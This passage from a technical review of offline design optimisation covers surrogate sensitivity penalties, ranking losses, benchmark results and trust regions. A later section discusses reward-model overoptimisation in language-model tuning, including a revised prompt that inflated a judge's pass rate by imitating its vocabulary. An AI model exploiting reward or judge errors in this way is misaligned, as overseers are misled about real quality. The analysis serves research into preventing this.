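h(θ) = (1/N) Σ f̂(xᵢ; θ)

and both penalise models for which a small change γ in the weights changes this average a lot.

*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* calls its method BOSS. It defines sensitivity as the probability that random weight noise changes the average prediction by at least α:

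S(θ) = P( |h(θ + γ) − h(θ)| ≥ α )

The noise is normally distributed, and an adversary chooses its mean and standard deviation within narrow limits to make S as large as possible. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times this worst-case S. Because S is the probability of crossing a threshold, it provides little useful gradient for training, so the method replaces it with an upper bound, the average of min(1, (change/α)²). In the paper's tests, the bound was usually about 5 percentage points above S.

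Dao and colleagues use the largest change instead of a probability:

R(θ) = max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ρ of |h(θ + γ) − h(θ)| ≈ ρ ‖∇h(θ)‖

The approximation holds for small ρ because the worst weight change points along the gradient of h. The method requires ρ‖∇h(θ)‖ to stay below a limit and adjusts the penalty's weight during training, increasing it whenever this value exceeds the limit.

Both definitions mostly measure the length of the gradient, ‖∇h‖. If the noise in BOSS has mean zero and standard deviation s, the change in the average prediction is roughly normal with standard deviation s‖∇h‖. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.01, a gradient of length 10 gives S = 32%, and a gradient of length 5 gives S = 5%. The same reduction in length halves R. Both methods therefore push the model towards weights where ‖∇h‖ is small.

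### Does stability in the weights give stability in the inputs?

A search changes the input and leaves the weights alone, so it is not obvious why a penalty on weight changes should help. There is a real connection at any single input. A network depends on x only through Wx, where W is its first layer of weights, so if changing W hardly affects the prediction, changing x can't affect it much either:

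‖∇ₓ f̂(x)‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖∇_W f̂(x)‖

This gives a useful limit on the slope if W is not too large and x is not close to zero.

However, the two penalties control the sensitivity of the average prediction, in which changes of opposite sign cancel, rather than the sensitivity at each input. Suppose the data are at x = −1 and x = 1 and the model is f̂(x) = θx. The average prediction is zero for every θ, so the model is perfectly stable by both measures. But the predictions are very steep if θ = 100, and for every θ, a change in θ changes the prediction at x = 10 by ten times as much.

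The problem arises in linear models even without cancellation, because the gradient of h with respect to the weights is the average input, which does not depend on the weights. Neither penalty can therefore change the fit, and a search using the farm's straight line would still end at a dose of 10. In a neural network the gradient does depend on the weights, so the penalties have some effect, but that effect is hard to predict.

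*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* supports its measure with a lemma. If S is at least 1 − η, then with probability at least 1 − η over the noise, the prediction at some data point x changes by at least α, and the prediction at every other data point within α/(4L) of x changes by at least α/2. L is the largest Lipschitz constant of the surrogate under any of the weight changes. The lemma holds because an average cannot change by more than its most-changed member, so some prediction must change by at least α, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much the change can differ between nearby points.

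The lemma shows that a high S implies a problem, but the method relies on the converse, that a low S implies safety, which the example with two data points disproves. The lemma also covers only data points, while most of the harm from the search occurs away from them. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so for most networks L is infinite and the distance α/(4L) is zero unless one excludes very large noise.

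Dao and colleagues go further and bound the sensitivity of the average prediction over the whole input space by its sensitivity on the data. Their theorem assumes that the average prediction curves upwards in every direction of weight space. An ordinary regression network has a linear last layer, so its average prediction has no curvature in that layer's weights and the assumption fails. The intuition behind their method also requires the true function to be among the models within ρ of the trained one, which nobody can check offline.

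RoMA's first stage uses squared errors under changes to the model's weights, so an overestimate at one data point and an underestimate at another both increase the loss instead of cancelling out.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the theory. On two DNA sequence design tasks, surrogates trained with BOSS had lower errors on held-out sequences that were better than any in the training data. Dao and colleagues also found that, on one of these tasks, their penalty reduced ρ‖∇h‖ by about 40% on the designs found by the search. BOSS seems to help more in long searches. On the tasks its developers examined, the unpenalised models did better in the first steps of the search and worse later, as one would expect if the penalty makes a model somewhat less accurate but harder to exploit.

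### Training for order or slope

Adding a constant to every prediction does not move the maximum, so a search needs less than accurate values. A ranking loss takes two designs, of which x₁ has the better measured value, and charges

max(0, β − (f̂(x₁) − f̂(x₂)))

The loss is zero if the model scores x₁ higher by at least the margin β. Lyu and colleagues mostly pair a design from the best fifth of the data with one from the rest, so that training concentrates on telling good designs from mediocre ones. They call this distribution-aware ranking (DAR). After training, they rescale the predictions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because a ranking loss does not fix their scale and the size of each ascent step depends on that scale.

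The paper's case against squared error starts from the fact that, to reverse the order of two designs whose true values differ by Δ, a model must be wrong by at least Δ/2 on one of them. The share of reversed pairs is therefore at most 4/Δ² times the sum of the mean squared errors in the two groups of designs. If Δ is 0.1 and both errors are 0.01, this bound is 8, which is useless because a share can't exceed 1. However, the paper's final bound for squared error leaves out the mismatch between the training data and the best designs, which its bound for ranking includes, so the two are not comparable.

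Training on rankings doesn't prevent extrapolation either. The line 1 + 7x puts the farm's four doses in the right order with a margin of at least 7, so its ranking loss is zero for any β up to 7, and the search still goes to 10. Lyu and colleagues found something similar when they trained on the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function, a standard test function with two inputs and three equal peaks. DAR recovered all three peaks while squared error flattened them, but the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose with distance from the data for every method.

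Gradient matching trains for slope. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* gives the loss of an earlier method, MATCH-OPT, for pairs of data points x and x′:

E[ ( y′ − y − (x′ − x)·∫₀¹ ∇f̂(x + t(x′ − x)) dt )² ]

The integral adds up the model's slope along the straight line between the two points, and the loss compares the total with the measured difference. The argument for this approach is that gradient ascent uses only slopes, so its final result depends on how closely the model's slopes match the true ones.

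But for a smooth model, the integral of the slope along the line is f̂(x′) − f̂(x). The loss averaged over all pairs is twice the variance of the model's errors. Ordinary squared error is the same variance plus the square of the average error, which the model can remove by adjusting its constant term. If the pairs are random and the integral is exact, both losses therefore lead to the same model. Any advantage must come from the choice of pairs or from how a program approximates the integral. Qian and colleagues describe MATCH-OPT as using pairs from sequences of increasing value, which gives some comparisons more weight than others.

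Learning accurate slopes also takes plenty of data. On a test function with four inputs, the error in the slopes grew considerably as the training set shrank from 8,000 points. The meta-learning paper fits many Gaussian processes with slightly different settings to the real data, runs gradient searches uphill and downhill on them, and trains the surrogate on these artificial paths before a final adjustment on the real data. This requires no new measurements, but it helps only if the true function is about as smooth as the Gaussian processes assume.

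### Results on Design-Bench

Most of these methods are tested on Design-Bench, a collection of offline design tasks that Trabucco, Geng and colleagues released in 2022. Each method gets only a dataset of mostly poor designs and proposes 128 new ones, which the benchmark's oracle scores. Papers usually report the best of the 128 scores, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the worst and best values in a larger dataset that the method isn't given.

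The tasks include:

- Ant and D'Kitty: choose the body shape of a simulated walking robot.
- Superconductor: find a material that superconducts at a high temperature.
- TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10: find a DNA sequence of 8 or 10 letters to which a particular protein binds strongly.
- ChEMBL: find a molecule that scores well in a drug-related test.

*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* re-ran 11 methods on these six tasks, eight times each, with and without its own penalty. These are the scores of the best design, with the spread across runs (COMs are conservative objective models):

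| Task | Best in the data | Plain gradient ascent | COMs | RoMA | Gradient ascent with BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.299 ± 0.037 | 0.896 ± 0.024 | 0.574 ± 0.073 | 0.314 ± 0.034 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.871 ± 0.012 | 0.937 ± 0.012 | 0.821 ± 0.019 | 0.883 ± 0.012 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.506 ± 0.008 | 0.483 ± 0.026 | 0.490 ± 0.022 | 0.515 ± 0.014 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.980 ± 0.015 | 0.946 ± 0.035 | 0.665 ± 0.000 | 0.986 ± 0.007 |
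| TF-Bind-10 | 0.467 | 0.647 ± 0.029 | 0.628 ± 0.044 | 0.547 ± 0.011 | 0.658 ± 0.072 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.640 ± 0.010 | 0.633 ± 0.000 | 0.633 ± 0.000 | 0.646 ± 0.002 |

Conservative training improves results enormously on Ant, where plain gradient ascent does much worse than the best design in the data. It also helps on D'Kitty. On the other four tasks, plain ascent already improves on the data, and conservative training makes the result slightly worse. One would expect this from a method that trades possible gains for safety.

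RoMA does poorly here, beating plain ascent only on Ant. In the original RoMA paper, it beats plain ascent on five of six tasks. Plain ascent even beats conservative models on Ant in that paper, by 399.9 ± 4.9 to 378.8 ± 10.0 in the task's own units, while RoMA scores 468.5 ± 12.7. The papers use different scales, but that can't change which method ranks higher. The likely causes are different benchmark versions or search settings, and either would make a single table weak evidence about which method is best.

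Yu and colleagues claim that RoMA achieves the best result on four of the six tasks, but they count a method as best if it is within one standard deviation of the highest score. By that rule, RoMA is among the best on D'Kitty with a score of 384.3, although plain ascent scored 390.7 and the top method scored 431.6. Their stronger result is that RoMA's median design was better than the best design in the data on three of the six tasks.

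BOSS improved the best design in 56 of 66 combinations of method and task, and made it worse in three. The average improvement in those 56 cases was 2.1 points on a scale of 100, but the improvement for REINFORCE on TF-Bind-10 was 30 points. REINFORCE gradually shifts a distribution of designs towards higher predictions. A second version of BOSS, which approximates the same sensitivity measure differently, improved that case by only 0.7 points, so lower sensitivity is probably not the whole explanation for the 30-point improvement. The median change over all 66 combinations was 0.8 points, less than the spread between runs in most of them.

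The gradient norm penalty has a similar record. Dao and colleagues report improvements in 35 of 44 combinations, by 1.9 points on average, and losses in four. Adding the penalty to plain ascent raised scores by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Adding it to conservative models raised scores slightly on the two robot tasks and lowered them slightly on the two DNA tasks, always by less than the spread. Small gains in most combinations are some evidence of a real effect, but the combinations share surrogates, tasks and tuning, so they are far from 44 independent tests.

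Lyu and colleagues compared methods for training on order and slope in March 2026. The table includes RaM, an earlier ranking method, and ROOT, which learns to turn poor designs into good ones:

| Task | MATCH-OPT | RaM | DAR | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.933 ± 0.016 | 0.940 ± 0.028 | 0.941 ± 0.013 | 0.958 ± 0.012 |
| D'Kitty | 0.952 ± 0.008 | 0.951 ± 0.017 | 0.959 ± 0.006 | 0.967 ± 0.001 |
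| Superconductor | 0.504 ± 0.021 | 0.514 ± 0.026 | 0.506 ± 0.008 | 0.451 ± 0.032 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.824 ± 0.067 | 0.982 ± 0.012 | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.977 ± 0.015 |
| TF-Bind-10 | 0.655 ± 0.050 | 0.675 ± 0.049 | 0.686 ± 0.056 | 0.652 ± 0.020 |

DAR has the best average rank, and the ranking methods do well on every task. But the differences between DAR and RaM are within the spread, and on Superconductor DAR scores the same as plain gradient ascent did in the earlier table. Most of the benefit over plain ascent again comes from the robot tasks.

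In September 2026 Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Their own method came first, with an average rank of 3.1. It uses a group of surrogates to build plausible paths from poor designs to better ones, giving less weight to the surrogates' slopes where they disagree, and trains a generative model to continue such paths. The surrogates serve as a guide, so the method does not rely on making one of them safe to maximise. Three of the four researchers also worked on DAR, so independent tests of both methods would be valuable.

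### Objections to the evidence

Some of the benchmark's oracles are themselves learned models, so a method can score well by finding designs that the surrogate and the oracle both overestimate. Dao and colleagues left Superconductor and ChEMBL out of their main results because those oracles are inaccurate. Yu and colleagues accept that their results come from simulators and trained networks, but reply that methods developed in robot simulators have often worked on real robots. That is a fair defence of the robot tasks, where the simulator contains the physics, but it is less convincing for Superconductor, where the oracle is a network fitted only to data. TF-Bind-8 is the most trustworthy task, since it has just 65,536 possible sequences and its oracle is a table of measurements. However, plain gradient ascent already scores 0.98 on it, so better training can add very little.

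A second worry is that developers tuned their methods using the oracle, which an offline user doesn't have. Dao and colleagues chose the limit on their penalty after comparing its effects on Ant and TF-Bind-10, two of their four test tasks. BOSS's developers also used the oracle to study their settings, but they report getting the same values when they repeated the study with a conservative surrogate. This is a good answer for the settings they checked, which did not include λ. With plain ascent on TF-Bind-8, their chosen λ scored 0.986, while the three other values they tried scored 0.967 to 0.976, all worse than the 0.980 without any penalty. RoMA has the best procedure of the three, because its developers used the largest weight change that still allowed stable training and kept the other main settings the same for all tasks.

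Average rank can hide a serious failure on one task, which matters to someone who has only one problem to solve. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, ROOT ranks third overall and first on both robot tasks, but sixth of seven on Superconductor. The score of the best design hides even more. In the BOSS experiments, the best design from CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, had the highest score on Ant, at 1.9, but its median design scored −0.05, below the worst design in the full dataset. On Ant, CMA-ES would therefore work very well for a laboratory that can test all 128 proposals, but very badly for a user who can build only one.

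The same distinction changes the assessment of BOSS. Its penalty improved the median design in 23 of the 66 combinations, made it worse in 24 and left it unchanged in 19. The paper acknowledges that the benefit shrinks for designs below the best. On this evidence, a user who can run only a few true evaluations has little reason to add the penalty.

Design-Bench also scores every proposal exactly as specified, so these results concern model error, not implementation error. A surrogate that is harder to exploit could still lead to a design on a narrow peak of the true objective. Testing whether the training also makes solutions robust to implementation error would require changing each final design by a realistic amount and scoring it again with the oracle. On the robot tasks, this would take only some extra simulation.

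## How far to let the search move from the data

Conservative training lowers the surrogate's predictions for designs far from the training data, so the search is less likely to move there. With a trust region, the modeller leaves the surrogate unchanged and adds a constraint that keeps the search close to the data, though it is difficult to decide what counts as close.

### The convex hull of the data

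One answer is to allow only averages of inputs that someone has already tried. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Maragno and colleagues add it to the search like this:

maximise f̂(x) subject to

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, Σ λᵢ = 1, λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The solver chooses the weights λᵢ together with x. The constraints are linear and don't require computing the faces of the hull, which would be impractical with many inputs.

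The hull can exclude unrealistic combinations of inputs even when each input is within its observed range. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, give the example of a wine producer who searches a neural network for the recipe with the best predicted score. Acidic wines have a low pH, but the unrestricted search returned a recipe that broke this relationship. A trust region can exclude such a recipe without an explicit constraint linking acidity and pH. In the chemotherapy problem, each drug has a variable that is 1 if the regimen includes it and 0 if not. Averaging different lists of zeros and ones always produces a fraction somewhere, so the hull allows only drug combinations that some trial has used, at doses between those tried.

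Maragno and colleagues tested the hull on designing cheap food-aid baskets that people would still find palatable. They fitted surrogates to 121,589 simulated baskets, solved the problem for 100 sets of prices, and compared each solution's predicted palatability with its true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors below are mean squared errors.

| Surrogate | Error in validation | Error at the solutions, no trust region | Error at the solutions, with the hull | Average solving time, without and with |
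|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 | 0.003 s, 1.8 s |
| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 | 0.2 s, 30 s |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 | 0.5 s, 60 s |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 | 15 s, 28 s |

With an error of 0.25, predictions were typically off by half the scale, which makes them useless. Using the hull brought the errors back close to their validation level, which is well worth a minute of computing.

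A hull has no holes, however, even when the data do. If a firm has tried firing temperatures from 1,100 to 1,140 °C and from 1,240 to 1,260 °C, the hull includes the 100 degrees in between, where the firm knows nothing. Maragno and colleagues therefore divide the data into clusters and require x to be in the hull of one of them:

Σ λᵢ over cluster k = uₖ, where exactly one uₖ is 1 and the rest are 0

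Solving 50 clusters in parallel cut the time for the food problem by 89% and made the solutions less than 0.25% worse on average. Solution quality could drop more in a problem where the best inputs lie between clusters.

The hull can also be too strict. With 20 two-level settings, any combination that nobody has tried is outside the hull, by the same argument as for the drugs. The remedy is to let x go a distance r beyond the hull:

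x = Σ λᵢxᵢ + s, with ‖s‖ ≤ r

For the farm that tried fertiliser doses from 0 to 3 and fitted a straight line, the search always goes to the highest dose allowed, so the limit on the search sets the dose it recommends.

| Distance r beyond the data | Dose chosen | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 22 | 21 |
| 1 | 4 | 29 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 36 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 50 | 21 |
| 7 | 10 | 71 | 0 |

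The true gain is 21 + r(4 − r), so extrapolation increases it until r = 2, but beyond r = 4 the gain is lower than with no extrapolation and keeps falling. The farm sees only the predicted gain, which keeps rising with r. In the food problem, costs kept falling as Maragno and colleagues raised r from 0 to 0.8, but true palatability stayed near the required level only while r was below about 0.25.

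### Isolation forests

Another approach is to measure how crowded the data are around x. An isolation forest, which was designed to find outliers, does this with a group of random trees. Each tree takes a random sample of the data and splits it repeatedly, each time at a random value of a random input. The fewer neighbours a point has, the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. The depth of a leaf (a final region of the tree) is the number of splits leading to it.

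Shi and colleagues require x to fall in a leaf deeper than d in every tree. A leaf is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input, so the constraints are simple to write. Let y(t, ℓ) be 1 if x is in leaf ℓ of tree t, and 0 otherwise. Then:

- for each tree t, the y(t, ℓ) add up to 1
- y(t, ℓ) = 0 for every leaf of depth d or less
- x is within the limits of every leaf whose y(t, ℓ) is 1.

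The solver has to find one deep leaf in each tree such that the leaves' boxes all overlap. Shi and colleagues set d at about half the average depth of the training points.

They compared this with five other trust regions on seven test functions. Each function had ten datasets of 1,000 noisy points and three kinds of surrogate, which gives 210 problems. The table shows how much each trust region reduced both the shortfall from the true optimum and the prediction error at the solution, compared with an unrestricted search.

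| Trust region | Shortfall removed | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class support vector machine (a smooth boundary learned around the data) | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Distance to the nearest of the best 10% of points | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Distance from the main directions of variation | 21.3% | 23.3% |

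The hull probably did badly because the data were normally distributed. Its corners are then the most extreme points in the dataset, which have few neighbours, and a search often ends at a corner.

A more demanding test compares the average solution with the best point already in the data. Across 21 combinations of function and surrogate, the average solution was better in three without a trust region, in four with the hull and in 12 with the isolation forest. With the isolation forest, the user would have done at least as well in the other nine by skipping the search and using the best point in the data.

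The test favours the isolation forest, though, because Shi and colleagues centred the data on the true optimum, so any constraint that pulls the solution towards the crowded middle also pulls it towards the optimum. When they removed the points nearest the optimum and repeated the test, the forest still gave the best solution in 14 of 21 combinations, but the optimum was still in the middle of the remaining data. Someone whose past designs were mediocre would expect the best design to be near the edge of the data or beyond it, where the forest might do worse than the hull. The surrogates were also weak, with an average R-squared below 0.45 on every function, and a better surrogate would need less protection.

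Shi and colleagues also claim an advantage in computing time. This is true compared with the support vector machine, which often ran for the full hour allowed. On their four-input example function, most searches with either the forest or the hull took less than two seconds.

### Adding a margin to a learned constraint

A trust region keeps the surrogate near its data, but the surrogate can still be wrong there, which matters most when it supplies a constraint such as a toxicity limit. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, add a safety margin based on data that the surrogate has not seen. For a learned quantity ĥ(x) that must not exceed τ, the steps are:

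1. Fit ĥ to the training data, then fit a second model û to the size of its errors.
2. For each of N held-out calibration points, compute |yᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ)| / û(xᵢ).
3. Choose an error rate a, and let q be the (1 − a)(1 + 1/N) quantile of these ratios. With 200 points and a = 10%, q is the 181st smallest.
4. Replace the constraint ĥ(x) ≤ τ with ĥ(x) + q û(x) ≤ τ.

Suppose the toxicity limit is 30 and q is 1.5. The predicted toxicity must then be at most 24 where the second model estimates errors of about 4, and at most 28.5 where it estimates errors of about 1.

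The method comes from conformal prediction. If a new point is drawn at random from the same source as the calibration points, the interval ĥ(x) ± q û(x) is guaranteed to contain the measured value with probability at least 1 − a, however inaccurate the two models are. But the optimiser does not choose its point at random from that source, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to that point.

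For example, among 1,000 random regimens with a = 10%, on average at most 100 have a toxicity outside their interval, so at most 100 can satisfy the widened constraint and still be too toxic. If 500 regimens satisfy it, at most a fifth of those are unsafe, but if only 60 do, all 60 could be unsafe. The optimiser picks from the regimens that satisfy the constraint, and it tends to favour those whose toxicity the model underestimates.

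Ovalle and colleagues state a much stronger theorem, that any solution satisfying the widened constraint is truly feasible with probability at least 1 − a. They assume that, once we know whether a point is truly feasible, satisfying the constraint has no bearing on whether the interval contains the true value. But if an infeasible point satisfies the constraint, its whole interval is below the limit and its true value is above the limit. The interval therefore never contains the true value, yet the proof uses a probability of at least 1 − a. The assumption can hold only if no infeasible point ever satisfies the constraint, which is more than the theorem sets out to prove. Ovalle and colleagues accept that the assumption could fail in some cases, but argue that something like it is unavoidable.

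Their experiments are more persuasive. They designed a chemical reactor at minimum cost, subject to a learned constraint on its output, for 100 random sets of costs. With a target of 90%, their method met the true constraint at least 90% of the time with all four types of surrogate. A single surrogate without a margin never reached the target, and the ensembles of Maragno and colleagues came close only with neural networks. The margin worsened the objective by about 7% on average, and solving the problems took about a hundredth of the time it took with the ensembles.

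However, the training data came from the same region that the search could use, so the search had little opportunity to leave the data. All 100 problems also shared one calibration set, which makes them much weaker evidence than 100 independent tests. A sensible user would combine the margin with a trust region, and would not treat 90% as the probability that a particular solution is safe.

### A limit for generated outputs

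When developers tune a language model, they change the probability of each possible answer, so the limit has to apply to a distribution. The usual measure of how far the tuned distribution π has moved from the starting distribution π₀ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

K = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum is over all possible answers y. K is zero if tuning has not changed the probability of any answer. If the tuned model gives only the best 1% of its former answers, in the same proportions as before, K is the natural log of 100, or about 4.6.

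Developers can cap K or subtract a penalty proportional to it from the predicted reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average predicted reward minus λK. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer y by exp(r̂(y)/λ), where r̂ is the predicted reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger λ therefore keeps the model closer to where it started, and so to the kinds of answer that were common in the reward model's training data.

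The simplest way to optimise against a reward model involves no training. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the known bound on how far this moves the distribution:

K ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers commonly use the right-hand side as the value of K.

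### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true reward as this kind of selection gets stronger. For best-of-n, they fitted the curve

true reward = d(α − βd), where d = √K

Reward is measured relative to the starting model. The first term is the benefit of selection, and the second is the damage from the reward model's errors, which grows faster. The peak is at d = α/2β, and the benefit is gone at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25:

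| Answers sampled, n | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The farm's extra gain from going a distance r beyond its data, r(4 − r), has the same form. With best-of-n, overshooting the peak reduces the gain only slightly at first, and nobody is likely to sample 24 million answers to one question. Training the model's weights has no such built-in limit, but the formula above was fitted to best-of-n and may not hold for training.

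Measuring this curve with people would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead treated one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained other reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, and could then use the gold model to compute the "true" reward of any answer.

This makes the experiment possible but limits what it can show. The gold model is itself learned, so an answer that exploits an error shared by both models counts as an improvement. Its labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike those of human annotators. The values of α and β are specific to the models in the experiment, so a developer cannot use them to calculate a safe n for other models. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, but found no clean rule for how α and β depend on it.

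### How much data a given limit needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question of data. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a tuned model at divergence K, the average gain in true reward is at most

K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0

The best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2K), which explains why reward rises in proportion to d at first. A second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the model is in effect choosing among about 2pM candidates, and the best of N normal values is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. Together:

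gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, this gives n ≈ 2.7pM. With M = 300,000 comparisons, n would be about 815,000 if p is 1 and about 815 if p is 0.001. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so the rule shows how the limit should grow but can't be used to calculate it.

Tests of the theory used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the highest true reward followed √(log M) with an R-squared of 0.992. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while √M and M fitted much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. The trend persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels. This is good evidence that more data raises the peak very slowly, but not that the exact formula is right. Larger datasets also had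 more prompts, and the smallest had only two, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied prompts.

The experiments do not test the rule for choosing K, because Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a real developer does not have. The theory also does not explain why true reward falls after the peak. It uses the posterior mean as the reward model, so the predicted reward is right on average for whatever is selected, as with Smith and Winkler's correction, and more optimisation is at worst useless.

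### When there is no decline

The decline in Gao and colleagues' curve is not inevitable. Wahi's simplest example is a reward model that overestimates every answer by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. True reward also keeps rising if the model's errors are normal and independent of normally distributed true rewards. When the two have equal standard deviations, half of any gain in predicted reward is real, however large n becomes. Wahi also reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found conditions under which true reward rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls immediately, or falls and then rises.

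True reward declines only if errors are especially common among the highest scores, for example when a few worthless answers get the top score. A larger n then makes the search more likely to select one of them.

A limit on K only partly protects against this. If a worthless type of answer makes up 1% of the original model's output, raising its share to 50% requires a K of only 1.6, well below the peak at K = 4 in the example above. Limiting the size of an edit protects even less when developers tune a prompt instead of the model. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at identifying defects did not change.

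### Too tight or too loose

A tight limit rules out some of the improvements the search is meant to find. If the true function is no steeper than L, an input within a distance r of some data point can beat the best one in the data by at most Lr. Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for problems with several objectives in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*. They show that a method can close the gap between the results in the data and the best attainable ones only by as much as its own results differ from those in the data.

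They then removed the best designs from the data in stages. Generative methods, which learn to imitate the data, stayed about as close to it as before, and their average error rose from 0.33 to 0.46. An evolutionary search over a surrogate moved further away, and its error rose only from 0.11 to 0.17. This is a good reason not to be too cautious, but the test functions were artificial and the surrogates extrapolated well on them. On a function like the farm's, an evolutionary search over a straight-line surrogate would have lost everything.

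### Setting the limit without the truth

The most informative method is to hide the best data and test how well the surrogate would have found them. The farm can hide its dose of 3 and fit a line to the other three points. The line is off by at most 0.7 at those points, but at a dose of 3 it predicts a gain of 24.3, when the measured gain is 21. The error one unit beyond the remaining data is therefore almost five times as large. The move was still worthwhile, because the measured gain rose from 16 to 21. This result supports a limit of about one unit beyond the data. It provides no evidence about going four units beyond, since the farm has no data that far apart.

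A simpler rule is to make the region just large enough to include, say, 95% of held-out inputs. For normally distributed data, Shi and colleagues calculate this limit with a standard formula. With ten input variables, the squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance, should be at most 18.3. The rule keeps the solution from being an outlier, but it does not account for how accurate the surrogate is or how much there is to gain.

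The user can also loosen the limit gradually until the score from a control model stops rising, as Renz and colleagues suggested for molecule searches. For a language model, this means plotting a second reward model's score against K.

The right limit also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A tile maker can tolerate losing a batch, so a loose limit may be worth the risk, while a doctor choosing a regimen should stay close to what trials have tested. If the user can test a final set of candidates, it makes sense to choose some under a tight limit and others under looser ones, because a single limit puts the whole set at risk of the same mistake.

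### Close to the data but still fragile

None of these limits makes a solution tolerate small perturbations. In the four-bump example, peak B is real but narrow. If the data included a point exactly at its top, a solution there would match that data point exactly but would be just as fragile.

A trust region can even add a problem, because the search often stops at its edge. The farm's solution with r = 0 is a dose of 3, and about half of all dosing errors would take the dose outside the region where the surrogate has data. To prevent this, the modeller can require the perturbed inputs to be in the region too. For a hull with m inputs, the modeller only has to check the 2m points reached by raising or lowering one input by ε, each with its own set of weights λᵢ. If these points are all in the hull, then so is every point whose absolute changes from the solution add up to at most ε, because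 the hull is convex. The modeller still needs a robust search to find a solution whose value stays good throughout that set.

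## What to do when conditions change after the decision

Robust searches and trust regions assume that the true function f does not change after data collection. If f changes after deployment, even a solution on a broad peak in the middle of the data can lose much of its value. This differs from the shift that a search creates by moving away from its data, because here the conditions change while the decision stays fixed.

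### A stock order before and after a change

A shop orders a perishable product every morning. Each unit of unmet demand costs it 4 in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs it 1. Daily demand D is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Economists call this the newsvendor problem. Maximising value here means minimising expected cost.

One more unit in the order Q saves 4 if demand exceeds Q and wastes 1 if it does not. The shop should therefore raise the order until

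4 × P(D > Q) = 1 × P(D ≤ Q)

This happens when the order covers demand on 80% of days. For a normal distribution, that point is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is about 117.

If demand has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and z = (Q − μ)/σ, the expected cost is

(Q − μ) + 5σ [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The table shows what happens if the shop goes on ordering 117 after demand changes.

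| Demand | Cost of ordering 117 | Best order | Cost of the best order | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, deviation 20 | 28.0 | 117 | 28.0 | 0 |
| Mean 80, deviation 20 | 38.1 | 97 | 28.0 | 10.1 |
| Mean 120, deviation 20 | 45.1 | 137 | 28.0 | 17.1 |
| Mean 91.6, deviation 30 | 42.0 | 117 | 42.0 | 0 |

When the mean falls to 80, the old order costs 36% more than before. A rise of the same size increases the cost even more, because shortages cost more than leftovers. In the last row, the cost goes up by half, but the shop has no reason to change its order, because 117 still covers demand on 80% of days.

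### Three kinds of change

Now suppose the shop predicts mean demand from the temperature w, using data from days between 10 and 20 °C. Its model is 40 + 4w, which gives 100 at 15 °C. The shop adds 17 units to each prediction.

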